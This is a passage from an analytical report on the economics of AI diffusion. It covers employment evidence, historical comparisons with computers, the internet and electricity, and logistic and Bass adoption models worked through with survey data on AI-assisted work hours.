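The Danish and American results can both be right. A firm that uses AI to avoid hiring two trainees leaves its existing staff with the same pay and hours, and the trainees it never hired don't appear in its records. Denmark also has different labour laws and industries. The two studies conflict only if the American result means that AI has already reduced employment across the workforce, or the Danish result means that it has affected nobody.

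Remote work, rather than AI, might explain the American pattern. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so they are also easy to do from home. Managers who find beginners hard to train remotely might hire fewer of them for these jobs whether or not anyone uses AI, which would produce much the same pattern by age. But it is not obvious why remote work would reduce the hiring of beginners more in jobs that AI automates than in jobs where it assists. That difference suggests AI is at least part of the cause, unless the jobs AI can automate also happen to be the ones where remote training works worst.

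Esposito and Zhang looked for effects of AI in American payroll data up to the first quarter of 2026. Both work at micro1, an AI company that stands to benefit from the view that AI creates jobs as well as removing them. They compared 72 industries by how exposed their workers are to language models, and analyzed workplaces that opened before ChatGPT's release separately from newer ones.

They found no clear relationship with exposure in either group. Between late 2022 and early 2026, the older workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, but they had been shrinking at least as fast before, and new workplaces more than made up for the losses. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average lost an extra 1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.9. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6 points fewer losses to 4.8 points more, so the most exposed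 industries may have lost a considerable number of jobs because of their exposure, or none.

Payroll totals can't yet separate slow diffusion from no effect, and Esposito and Zhang's economic model shows why. They simulate AI becoming 50 percent more efficient and new projects taking less effort to start. If existing businesses take time to expand and the whole improvement arrives at once, paid working hours immediately fall by 4.6 percent. If the improvement spreads over seven years, which they consider closer to actual adoption, the drop in hours peaks at 0.23 percent after nearly four years, and hours recover after about seven years.

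The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so 0.23 percent is about 370,000 jobs. Spread over almost four years, that is a loss of about 8,000 a month, far less than the monthly figures move for other reasons. Payroll numbers would therefore look nearly the same whether or not AI was slowly replacing work on this scale. The data are evidence against a large, sudden loss of jobs, which would have been hard to miss.

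Job losses in a small group also have little effect on total employment. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 1 percent of a country's employees and a sixth of their jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by less than 0.2 percent. For this reason, Esposito and Zhang expect any effect to appear first within occupations and in the hiring of beginners, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it.

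Their more hopeful claim, that new businesses eventually replace the lost work, depends mainly on the model and on the history of computing. Two studies they cite found 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI can help most with starting a business. But those firms have not yet added noticeably to payrolls, and their founders may be using AI to avoid hiring anyone.

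## Comparison with electricity, computers and the internet

Electricity and computers spread for years before they had much measurable effect on output, so AI's small effects today don't show that it will remain unimportant. Researchers compare AI with these technologies by choosing a starting date for each one and looking at how many people used it after the same number of years. This is difficult because each technology has several plausible starting dates and the surveys did not all measure the same thing.

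### Use at work since 1984

The best historical data cover American workers. In 1984 the Census Bureau began asking employed adults whether they used a computer at work, and later government surveys asked about the internet. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) has asked a similar question about generative AI since 2024. Esposito and Zhang line up the three series by the age of each technology.

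The comparison uses two dates for computers. In 1977 the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 went on sale as the first mass-market personal computers (PCs), and in 1981 IBM launched the PC that became the standard. The corresponding dates for generative AI are February 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, and November 2022, when it released ChatGPT. The internet has one date, its commercial opening in 1995.

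| Technology | Survey date | Share of workers using it | Years since the earlier date | Years since the later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computer | 1989 | 37% | 12 | 8 |
| Computer | 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Computer | 2003 | 56% | 26 | 22 |
| Internet | 1997 | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Internet | 2000 | 26% | 5 | 5 |
| Internet | 2001 | 42% | 6 | 6 |
| Internet | 2003 | 42% | 8 | 8 |
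| Generative AI | Third quarter of 2024 | 33% | 5½ | 1¾ |
| Generative AI | Second quarter of 2026 | 45% | 7¼ | 3½ |

Internet use at work apparently rose by 16 percentage points between 2000 and 2001, but had not risen further by 2003. A change in the survey may explain part of the jump, so comparisons that rely on the 2001 figure are less reliable than they appear in the table.

### The choice of starting date

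Generative AI took a little over seven years to reach 45 percent of workers counted from GPT-2, or three and a half counted from ChatGPT. The internet falls between the two, at about six years to reach 42 percent. Computers took 16 years to reach 46 percent counted from 1977, or 12 counted from the IBM PC. Depending on the start dates, AI has spread between 1.7 and 4.6 times as fast as computers did.

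| | AI counted from GPT-2 | AI counted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Computers counted from 1977 | 2.2 times as fast | 4.6 times as fast |
| Computers counted from 1981 | 1.7 times as fast | 3.4 times as fast |

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, the public website for the RPS results, reports that AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that PCs took. That is close to the result for the IBM PC and ChatGPT.

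Esposito and Zhang want to compare technologies at the same stage, which rules out two of the four combinations. AI was 2.2 times as fast as computers when both are measured from their first usable products, and 3.4 times as fast when measured from the products that became standard. They also measure from a technical breakthrough, using the microprocessor in 1971 for computers and the image-recognition program AlexNet in November 2012 for AI. From those dates, computers took 22 years and AI about 13 and a half, so AI was 1.6 times as fast.

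GPT-2 is a doubtful match for the Apple II. Anyone with enough money could buy an Apple II in a shop and do their accounts on it, whereas GPT-2 was a research model that continued a passage of text, and running it took some programming skill. Treating ChatGPT as AI's first usable product would avoid this problem, but it ignores the people who were already using products such as GitHub Copilot. AI probably has no exact equivalent of 1977, the year the Apple II went on sale.

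The comparison with the internet also depends on the start date chosen. About seven years after GPT-2, AI adoption was roughly level with internet adoption at a similar age. But three and a half years after the internet opened commercially, it had probably reached only about a fifth of workers, less than half the share AI had reached the same length of time after ChatGPT.

Measuring how long each technology took to rise from one level of use to another avoids having to choose a starting date for each. If computer use grew evenly between surveys, it took a little over five years to rise from 33 to 45 percent, from about mid-1987 to mid-1992. Generative AI made the same rise in seven quarters, about three times as fast. If the surveys are right, internet use rose from 26 to 42 percent in about a year.

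This comparison is probably the most reliable because it involves the fewest arbitrary choices. It supports the view that AI is spreading through work faster than computers did, but not Appel and colleagues' stronger claim, at the start of their report for Anthropic, that the speed is unprecedented.

Some well-known statements of the comparison are also out of date. Using data up to late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming concluded that AI was spreading at work as fast as the PC had, counting from the first mass-market product of each. According to The Decoder, 25 percent of workers used PCs three years after the IBM PC was launched. Bick and colleagues' figure for AI was 40.7 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, so AI has since pulled ahead on this measure.

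Fast growth up to 45 percent is weak evidence of fast growth beyond it. Computer use, for example, took ten years to rise from 46 to 56 percent. There is even some dispute about whether AI use is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one group of researchers has found a fall in the use of generative AI for work, while Gallup and the RPS have found continued growth.

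### Using a chatbot and owning a computer

The workplace surveys asked similar questions about very different kinds of use. A worker who occasionally asks a free chatbot for something can answer yes to the RPS. When a worker used a computer in 1984, the employer had usually bought the machine, paid for training and moved part of the job onto it, which was already a step towards reorganising work.

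The Census question also covered more than PCs, because it asked about using a computer. Many offices had terminals connected to a mainframe before anyone could buy an Apple II. Some of the 25 percent in 1984 were therefore using terminals rather than PCs, and PC use must have spread more slowly than the Census figures for computer use.

Counting only daily use could reverse the ranking. In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT, both the RPS and Gallup found that 12 percent of workers used AI daily. The Census series doesn't record how often people used their computers. But if more than half of computer users in 1984 used them daily, which seems likely for typists and booking clerks, then computers were ahead of AI at the same point, three years after the IBM PC. AI's share of working time is smaller still, at 5.3 percent of hours in August 2026, according to Harvard University.

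Comparisons of home use are less exact. Esposito and Zhang find that 39 to 45 percent of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. Household internet access reached that level in year five, PC ownership in year 22 and electric service in year 26. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead counts from the mass-market launch and reports that almost 53 percent of the population had adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the PC or the internet.

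Some of these figures count people and others count households. If only one of two adults in a home uses the computer, the whole household still counts, so household figures make the older technologies look more widely used than they were. Differences in how easy the technologies were to adopt have the opposite effect, making AI look more widely used by comparison. A PC was a major purchase for most families in the 1980s, while a person with a phone can try a chatbot within a minute and never open it again.

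Using a chatbot every day might be a better counterpart to owning a computer. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in the summer of 2024, but only 24 percent used them daily. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary gives a lower figure for daily use, a quarter of chatbot users, which would be about one adult in eight if Pew's total is right. Either daily figure is impressive for a product this new, but much less so than the 49 percent who use chatbots at all.

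Data on early PC adoption are also incomplete. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), 20 percent of people had adopted the PC after three years, the earliest point the researchers could measure. Surveys have tracked generative AI use since its second year.

Comparing firms with workers is even less reliable. Esposito and Zhang observe that the 24 percent of businesses using AI in October 2026 is close to the 25 percent of workers who used a computer in 1984. But a company counts as an AI user if a single department uses it, so the two figures don't show which technology had spread further.

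### Why the gains came late

The economic historian Paul David examined American factories' slow adoption of electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not provide half until around 1920.

That took nearly four decades if counted from Pearl Street, but only about 24 years if counted from 1896, when a transmission line began to carry power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo. Esposito and Zhang treat the Niagara line as electricity's first usable product, so this example also depends on the choice of starting date.

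In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a metal shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shaft and belts. They might save some fuel, but the machines still had to stand where the shaft could drive them, the building still had to be strong enough to hold the shaft, and a fault could still stop a whole row of machines.

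The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work followed, use lighter single-storey buildings, and switch off one machine without stopping the rest. The change required a new or gutted building and people who knew how to design it, and few owners wanted to scrap a steam plant that still worked. Manufacturing productivity growth accelerated in the 1920s, and David found that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

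An office that uses a chatbot to write the same reports for the same meetings is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else. The software company whose developers doubled their output had gone further by letting AI take over much of the code review. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that most firms that use AI still confine it to a few business functions.

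Only part of David's explanation clearly applies to AI. Factory buildings and steam engines lasted for decades, and owners had good reason to wait until they wore out. A company can change its procedures without putting up a new building, so this cause of delay should be much weaker for AI. The other cause was that few people knew how to design an electrified factory, and managers today may take just as long to learn how to organise work around AI.

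*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a useful technology can at first appear to have no effect on productivity, or even to reduce it. When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend time redesigning procedures, cleaning up data and learning new skills. These are investments in future output, but official statistics count the hours worked and mostly leave out the value of what those hours created.

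A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. In its first year with a new technology, ten of them work on reorganising the firm and the other 90 produce 90 units. Measured output per worker falls by 10 percent, although the reorganisation is also valuable. The next year everyone returns to production and the firm makes 115 units. Measured output per worker rises by 28 percent that year, although the new way of working is only 15 percent more productive than the old one. Over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

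The three economists applied this idea to earlier investment in computers. They estimated that US productivity in 2017, measured relative to both labour and capital, would be 15.9 percent above the official level if the hidden investment associated with hardware and software were counted. The error in the statistics can therefore be large and last for decades.

The J-curve is often used to explain away disappointing results from AI. It can do so too easily, because a technology with great promise and one with none can produce the same flat statistics in their early years. The two differ in how much firms reorganise to use them. A typical American firm in the CFO Survey still spends a few hundred dollars a year per employee on AI, but that figure covers subscriptions and training and leaves out the hours staff spend changing how they work. Until someone measures those hours, the J-curve remains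 a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimated that differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the income gap between countries.

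The 45-year average would be a poor forecast for AI because it includes steamships and railways and measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country. A chatbot can arrive on the day the company opens its website there. Appel and colleagues already had usage data from more than 150 countries in August 2025. Later work by Comin and Mestieri is more relevant. It found that new technologies had been reaching poor countries sooner, while the gap in how intensively countries used them had grown. Claude fits this pattern, as it had reached both Singapore and Nigeria by 2025, but use per working-age person was more than 20 times as high in Singapore.

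### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think this history applies to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform economies and societies over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so they aren't using "normal" to mean minor.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published five months later in reply to critics, divides the path from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt.

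Better AI speeds up the early stages, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacles to adaptation lie outside the technology. Even if AI improved itself, its adoption would still depend on a hospital changing its procedures or a legislature amending a law. They point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the disadvantages of not modernising it are plain. This is an extreme example of how long an institution can delay, and a private firm with competitors has more reason to adapt quickly.

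Their evidence from medicine is more typical. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. This supports the view that serious uses spread slowly where mistakes can kill people and lead to lawsuits. But the data are two years old and are little evidence of how doctors treat more recent models.

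Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples partly undermines their argument. "Thinking" models work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day, which shows how far use can lag behind capability. But they report that use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use such a model. OpenAI had removed the obstacle by redesigning its product, and users didn't have to learn anything.

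Narayanan and Kapoor are right to dismiss the popular chart in which ChatGPT gains 100 million users in two months, because people who try a talked-about free product have not yet changed how they work. They add that growth then slowed, with ChatGPT apparently reaching only 200 million users a year later. But by September 2026 OpenAI's stated total was 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than extrapolating from that slow year would have predicted.

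Their thesis is also hard to test. They describe its core as "almost tautological" and decline to say what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, because they think choices not yet made will decide it. They concede that they could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that commentators confuse AI's potential to improve itself with how fast the economy will adopt it. AI may speed up its own development, but that does not make companies' purchasing departments work faster.

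### Reasons to expect a faster transition

One reply is that AI needs far less new equipment than earlier technologies did. Electricity reached American farms more than 30 years after it reached the cities, as Appel and colleagues note, because it needed new power lines. People can use a chatbot by typing or speaking on the phones and computers they already own.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they think instant availability probably made diffusion only "slightly faster". The evidence on simple use is against them, because AI use rose from 33 to 45 percent of workers in about a third of the time computer use took. Existing equipment may help much less with reorganisation. Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will have to modernise their data and reorganise, at considerable cost, before a model can access the information required for complex work.

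A related argument is that individuals can take up AI without waiting for their institutions. Students used chatbots for essays whatever their universities decided, and the universities then had to reconsider how they set exams. Something similar has happened at work. beSpacific's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports an August 2025 Gallup survey in which 37 percent of employees said their organisation had introduced AI. Nearly half of the workers Gallup polled that autumn used it at least a few times a year, so some of them must have started without their employer introducing it.

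Individual use has limits that are often left out of the argument. An employee can write a report faster with a chatbot, but can't decide that the report is no longer needed or doesn't require approval. Programmers using AI wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software, because the work still had to pass through other people. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly observe that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back.

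The strongest challenge to the historical comparison is that a sufficiently capable AI would be more like a new employee than a new machine. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but a firm doesn't redesign its offices when it hires an experienced accountant. The accountant learns the firm's systems, asks colleagues when something is unclear, and is useful within weeks or months. If AI could do the same, it would do most of the learning, and the firm would not need to learn how to use it.

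On this view, the important distinction is between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. An illustrator may spend years learning to use a new drawing program well, while a customer who used to pay the illustrator can switch to an image generator in an evening. The history of electricity would then be a good guide only for AI that helps workers.

Today's systems fit the analogy only partly. A new accountant picks up unwritten knowledge by working beside people, but companies still have to assemble the information a model needs, which is the bottleneck Appel and colleagues describe. Someone also has to check the model's work, which is already the bottleneck for Anthropic's engineers.

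Waymo's robotaxis are a useful test because they replace the driver completely. Passengers need no training, and the cars use ordinary roads. Waymo has still had to obtain permits and add vehicles to grow, and California has since barred its driverless cars from freeways. Replacing a worker outright removes the delay of teaching people new habits, but not the delay from legal and safety requirements, which also apply to human drivers through licensing.

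The analogy also changes with scale. A firm can absorb one new accountant but not a thousand on the same morning, because someone would have to decide what they should all do, who checks their work and who answers for their mistakes. A firm that could copy a capable AI employee at little cost would face this problem immediately. It might be able to have AI do some of the managing too, as the software company did with code review, but only if it was willing to give up that much control.

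AI could spread without old firms adapting, if new firms replaced them. Economists call this Schumpeterian displacement, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described the process. A start-up has no old procedures to rewrite, so it can organise itself around AI from the beginning.

The computing era suggests that this route is slow as well. According to Esposito and Zhang, firms that hired their first employee in 1978 or later provided 42.4 percent of American payroll jobs by 1998. Those firms were certainly not all organised around computers, and older firms still provided more than half of all jobs two decades after the first mass-market PCs. AI start-ups might displace their competitors faster, and they might do so with few employees, in which case their share of sales would be a better measure than their share of jobs.

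Some critics object to the word "normal" more than to the forecast. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that the essay underestimates how transformative superintelligent AI could be, even if its effects are gradual at first. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks what would be left for people once machines had taken over mental work as they did physical work. According to the post, Narayanan expects AI that can replace people in much of their work to arrive gradually over the next few decades. If that is an accurate account of his view, the two sides could agree on the timing and still disagree about whether history is any guide to the outcome.

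### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two sides of the dispute expect different patterns inside firms and between industries. Total adoption cannot settle the dispute, because both sides can accept that half of all workers use a chatbot.

| What to observe | If organisations, safety and law set the pace | If AI's abilities set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of use inside firms | It depends on how long each firm has had AI | It jumps at many firms at once when a better model appears |
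| Regulated and unregulated work | The gap lasts even as models improve | The gap narrows as models improve |
| Firms founded since ChatGPT | They use AI much more deeply than older competitors | They use it about as deeply as older competitors |
| Giving an AI agent a new job | It takes months of preparation each time | It takes days, and less time with each model |

AI use began growing faster in early 2026 among both old and new OpenAI business customers. This is weak evidence that AI's abilities are driving growth inside firms, since longer answers from the models could also explain the change.

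At the software firm that set out to double its output, however, the estimated gain from AI was much larger in recent projects than in older ones. In this one company, old code seems to hold AI back much as old factory buildings held back the electric motor, though a better model might eventually rewrite the code, whereas a motor could not rebuild a factory.

Evidence from regulated work doesn't yet show whether adoption is limited by rules and liability or by what AI can do. Hospitals brought in AI scribes, which mostly don't need a regulator's approval, faster than they have changed who reads scans. That would happen if rules and liability set the pace, but also if ability were the only limit, because drafting a note is easier than diagnosing a disease. A better test would compare the same task in a country that requires approval for it and one that doesn't.

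The most direct test of the new-employee analogy would be to measure how long a firm takes to introduce an agent. Companies could record how many weeks pass before the agent works without close supervision, as they do for new staff, and how that number changes when they switch to a newer model.

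## Models that turn early adoption into dates

The history of computers and electricity suggests a range of speeds at which AI might spread, but not the year it will be widely integrated. To estimate a year, forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve to the first few measurements of adoption and extend it. On such a curve, adoption starts slowly, speeds up as users show other people what the technology can do, and slows down as fewer people are left to adopt it.

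### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The most common S-shaped curve is the logistic:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

Here s(t) is the share that uses the technology at time t, K is the saturation level, r is the growth rate and exp is the exponential function. The midpoint m is the date when s reaches half of K, which is also when s rises fastest. While s is far below K, it grows by nearly the same percentage every year (about 35 percent if r is 0.3), and growth slows as s approaches K.

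*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) recommends looking at the ratio s / (K − s), the share reached so far divided by the share still to come. Although the adoption curve bends, this ratio grows at a constant rate r. Anyone who knows the final share K and has measured s at two dates can therefore calculate r, and then the date at which s reaches any level below K.

A logistic curve can't start from zero, because its growth depends entirely on existing users. The Bass model, which dates from 1969, also allows for people who adopt without following anyone. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give it as

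dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

where F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far and dF/dt is the speed at which that fraction grows. The term p stands for independent adoption. The term qF stands for imitation, which gets stronger as more people adopt. Multiplying F by K gives the share of the whole population.

Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. At launch, eventual adopters take up the product at 2 percent a year. Once half of them have it, the other half take it up at 22 percent a year (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5). Growth peaks after ln(q/p) / (p + q) years, which is about seven here.

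If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with r equal to q. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both models to household solar installations and found a value of p consistent with zero, so they described the data equally well. Independent adoption matters most around a product's launch, and generative AI is well past its launch. Setting the ceiling, which both models need, is harder than choosing between them.

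Langrené and colleagues also describe versions in which price changes alter the speed of adoption, new product generations replace old ones, or some adopters stop. The last seems relevant to chatbots, since people can easily stop using a free one. But each addition requires estimating another quantity, and *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds that few researchers have built formal diffusion models for AI.

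### A worked example with work hours

This can be tried on the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which tracks the share of work hours assisted by generative AI. The FRED Blog reports that the share rose from 4.1 percent to 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Population Survey* listing shows that the series begins in the fourth quarter of 2024, so the two readings are 1.5 years apart. The target here is 18 percent, the level in an expert panel's forecast that the next section discusses.

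Suppose first that AI could eventually assist in every working hour, so that K is 100. The ratio s / (K − s) was 4.1/95.9, or 0.0428, in late 2024 and 6.3/93.7, or 0.0672, in the spring of 2026. It grew by a factor of 1.573 in a year and a half, so

r = ln(1.573) / 1.5 = 0.302

At 18 percent the ratio is 18/82, or 0.2195, which is 3.265 times its level in the spring of 2026. Growth by that factor takes ln(3.265) / 0.302, or 3.9 years, so a curve starting in the middle of May 2026 reaches 18 percent in the spring of 2030. The same calculation with lower ceilings gives different dates.

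| Ceiling K | Growth rate r | Midpoint m | Curve reaches 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | spring 2035 | spring 2030 |
| 40% | 0.33 | mid-2031 | late 2030 |
| 20% | 0.39 | spring 2028 | early 2034 |
| 10% | 0.60 | mid-2025 | never |

All four curves pass through both readings. A logistic curve has three unknowns (K, r and m), and two readings can fix only two of them, so the forecaster has to choose the third. Whether the ceiling is 40 or 100 percent hardly matters, because 18 percent is far below both. A ceiling of 20 percent adds more than three years, because growth slows as the curve nears its ceiling.

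A third reading would in principle distinguish the two curves, but the survey is much too imprecise. For August 2025, halfway between the two readings, the curve with a ceiling of 100 percent gives 5.09 percent and the curve with a ceiling of 20 percent gives 5.12 percent, so the survey would have to be accurate to a few hundredths of a percentage point.

The certification company AI CERTs, citing St. Louis Fed research, gives a figure of 5.7 percent for August, which may not be strictly comparable with the current series. The logistic curve through all three readings has a ceiling of 6.5 percent, which would mean that AI's share of working time has almost stopped growing. That ceiling depends heavily on the August figure. If that figure had been 0.7 points lower, at 5.0 percent, growth would have been speeding up even in percentage terms, and no logistic curve would have fitted.

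Errors of that size are quite possible, since sampling about 3,500 workers in each wave could plausibly put each reading off by 0.4 points (a rough assumption, not a published margin). If the first reading was 0.4 points too low and the second 0.4 points too high, growth was slower than it looks. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the date then moves from spring 2030 to late 2032. If both errors are reversed, it moves to early 2029. With a ceiling of 20 percent, the same errors give dates from autumn 2031 to the end of 2038.

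The answers are also imprecise, because respondents choose from ranges of time. The notes to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026) explain that the published series is the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals those ranges allow. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the survey's designers, puts those bounds at 1 and 7 percent of all work hours in late 2024. If the true share was near the lower bound and grew at the same pace as the midpoint, a curve with a ceiling of 100 percent would not reach 18 percent until about mid-2035.

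The measure can be unsteady for smaller groups. In computing and mathematical occupations, the share of hours fell from 11.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 9.7 percent in the fourth, then rose to 15.1 percent by the second quarter of 2026. For scientists, the St. Louis Fed reports 3.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 12.7 percent two quarters later, though their use of AI probably didn't quadruple in six months. The national figure should be steadier because it averages over many more people, but Harvard University's tracker puts it at 5.3 percent for August 2026, down from 6.3 percent in the spring. If the two figures are comparable, using the lower one moves the date for a ceiling of 100 percent from spring 2030 to mid-2035.

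### Finding the ceiling

More quarters of data will help with survey error, but much less with estimating the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early readings contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about what will eventually slow it. They draw S-shaped curves that have ceilings differing by a factor of ten but coincide exactly until the lowest one is halfway to its ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point could not distinguish them.

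The same difficulty appears when the curve really is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all before the midpoint, and used them to estimate the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88. It improved to 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. Individual estimates were much further off than these averages.

Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates tend towards twice the current level, which would be 12.6 percent for AI-assisted hours. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound if resistance builds steadily as adoption grows. The 6.5 percent ceiling looks like an extreme case of this bias.

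Research on solar panels shows that the method starts to work once growth begins to slow. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) could not estimate the market's eventual size directly for most of the countries it studied, because growth there had not yet begun to slow towards saturation. The household study mentioned above had data from well after its estimated midpoint of January 2023. It could estimate the market's eventual size, but the estimate was only about 6 percent above the number of systems already installed, so there was little growth left to forecast.

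Before adoption reaches its midpoint, forecasters have to take the ceiling from something other than the curve, often an older product. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) lists this "analogical" approach alongside managers' opinions and Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it as data arrive. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) takes its adoption timeline from the commercial web and cloud computing. A forecaster who does this still has to decide which older technology AI resembles, a question the historical comparison did not settle.

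Even the growth rate can depend on such a choice. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine years of McKinsey company surveys and obtained a rate of 0.25, but the fit was poor. The paper then uses 0.85 for AI agents, on the grounds that they are spreading faster than AI in general. Adoption takes nearly 18 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling at the lower rate, and about five years at the higher one.

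The ceiling may also move, because an agent that can do a whole job has a higher ceiling than a chatbot that drafts text. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) therefore replaces the single curve with three overlapping ones: one for older machine learning, one for generative AI and agents, and one for future autonomous systems. This is more realistic than a fixed ceiling, but it has nine unknowns instead of three, and there is no data yet for the third curve.

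A more promising approach is to estimate separately how many workers will use AI and what share of their work hours it will assist. In the spring of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers used generative AI in a given week, and it assisted in about 16 percent of those users' work hours. If hours per user never rose, AI would assist in only 16 percent of all work hours even after every worker had adopted it, which is short of 18 percent. If four in five workers eventually used it, reaching 18 percent would require it to assist each of them for nine hours of a 40-hour week, compared with about six and a half today. A forecast of 18 percent therefore assumes that people will use AI for more of their work hours, and the averages don't yet show that increase.

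AI use could still spread among workers who do the same tasks. Bick and colleagues found that in more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who do the task use AI for it. Whether their colleagues follow depends on whether the benefits outweigh the costs, which a curve fitted to total adoption doesn't measure. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared a Bass model, which fits such a curve, with a model in which households weigh costs and benefits over time. The Bass model missed later adoption by 47 percent on average, while the household model missed by 16 percent.

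### Adoption as a cost decision

Esposito and Zhang build their economic model on such a decision. A firm gives a task to AI if

compute cost + wage × hours of checking < wage × hours by hand

Compute cost is what the firm pays to run the model, including failed attempts, and checking includes correcting mistakes.

If a person paid $40 an hour can do a task in one hour, the task costs the firm $40. If AI can do it with $5 of compute and 0.3 hours of checking, the cost is 5 + 0.3 × 40, or $17, and the firm saves $23. If checking takes 0.9 hours, the cost is 5 + 0.9 × 40, or $41, and the firm is better off doing the task by hand. Even with free compute, that cost would fall only to $36, 10 percent less than doing the task by hand.

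In the first case, cutting the checking from 0.3 hours to 0.2 saves $4, nearly as much as making the compute free. If a senior colleague on $100 an hour does the checking instead, 0.3 hours costs $30 and the total is $35, which leaves a saving of only $5.

The rule assumes that both methods deliver equally good work. If the reviewer sometimes misses AI's mistakes, the firm should add the expected damage to the cost of using AI. A 1 percent chance of a $2,000 error adds $20 per task, which cancels most of the $23 saving. For a doctor or a bank, the possible damage is often much larger.

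Esposito and Zhang also leave set-up costs out of their main calculation by assuming the necessary systems are already in place, though they note that a firm without them would need enough future savings to cover the investment. A company that spends $23,000 connecting AI to its records must complete 1,000 tasks, saving $23 on each, to break even. Large firms reach that number sooner, which may be one reason they adopt AI more. Yu and colleagues find a J-curve in profitability, an initial fall followed by a rise, among the S&P 500 firms that have integrated AI deeply into their business.

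The cost rule also explains why the ceiling on adoption can change. At any moment, AI is worth using for a certain share of tasks, and adoption can approach that ceiling only as fast as people notice this and reorganise their work. When compute gets cheaper or checking gets quicker, more tasks qualify and the ceiling rises, which a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling K doesn't account for.

### What changes the cost of compute

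Falling prices per token increase adoption and are the best-measured influence on it, because providers publish their prices. But firms care about the cost of a finished task, and the trend in that cost is disputed because newer systems may use many more tokens per task. If the price per token falls by 80 percent while an agent uses eight times as many tokens, the compute for the example task rises from $5 to $8. The total cost could still fall, from $17 to $12, if the longer process also reduces human checking from 0.3 hours to 0.1. Comparisons of price per task are therefore of little use unless they include human time.

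Compute seems to be a small expense at most firms today. At the software company that asked its engineers to double their output, spending on one AI tool reached a little over $5 per developer per working hour. The typical American firm in the CFO Survey budgets less than 20 cents per employee per working hour. These sums are low partly because use is low. A firm that had agents working on long jobs all day would care much more about the price.

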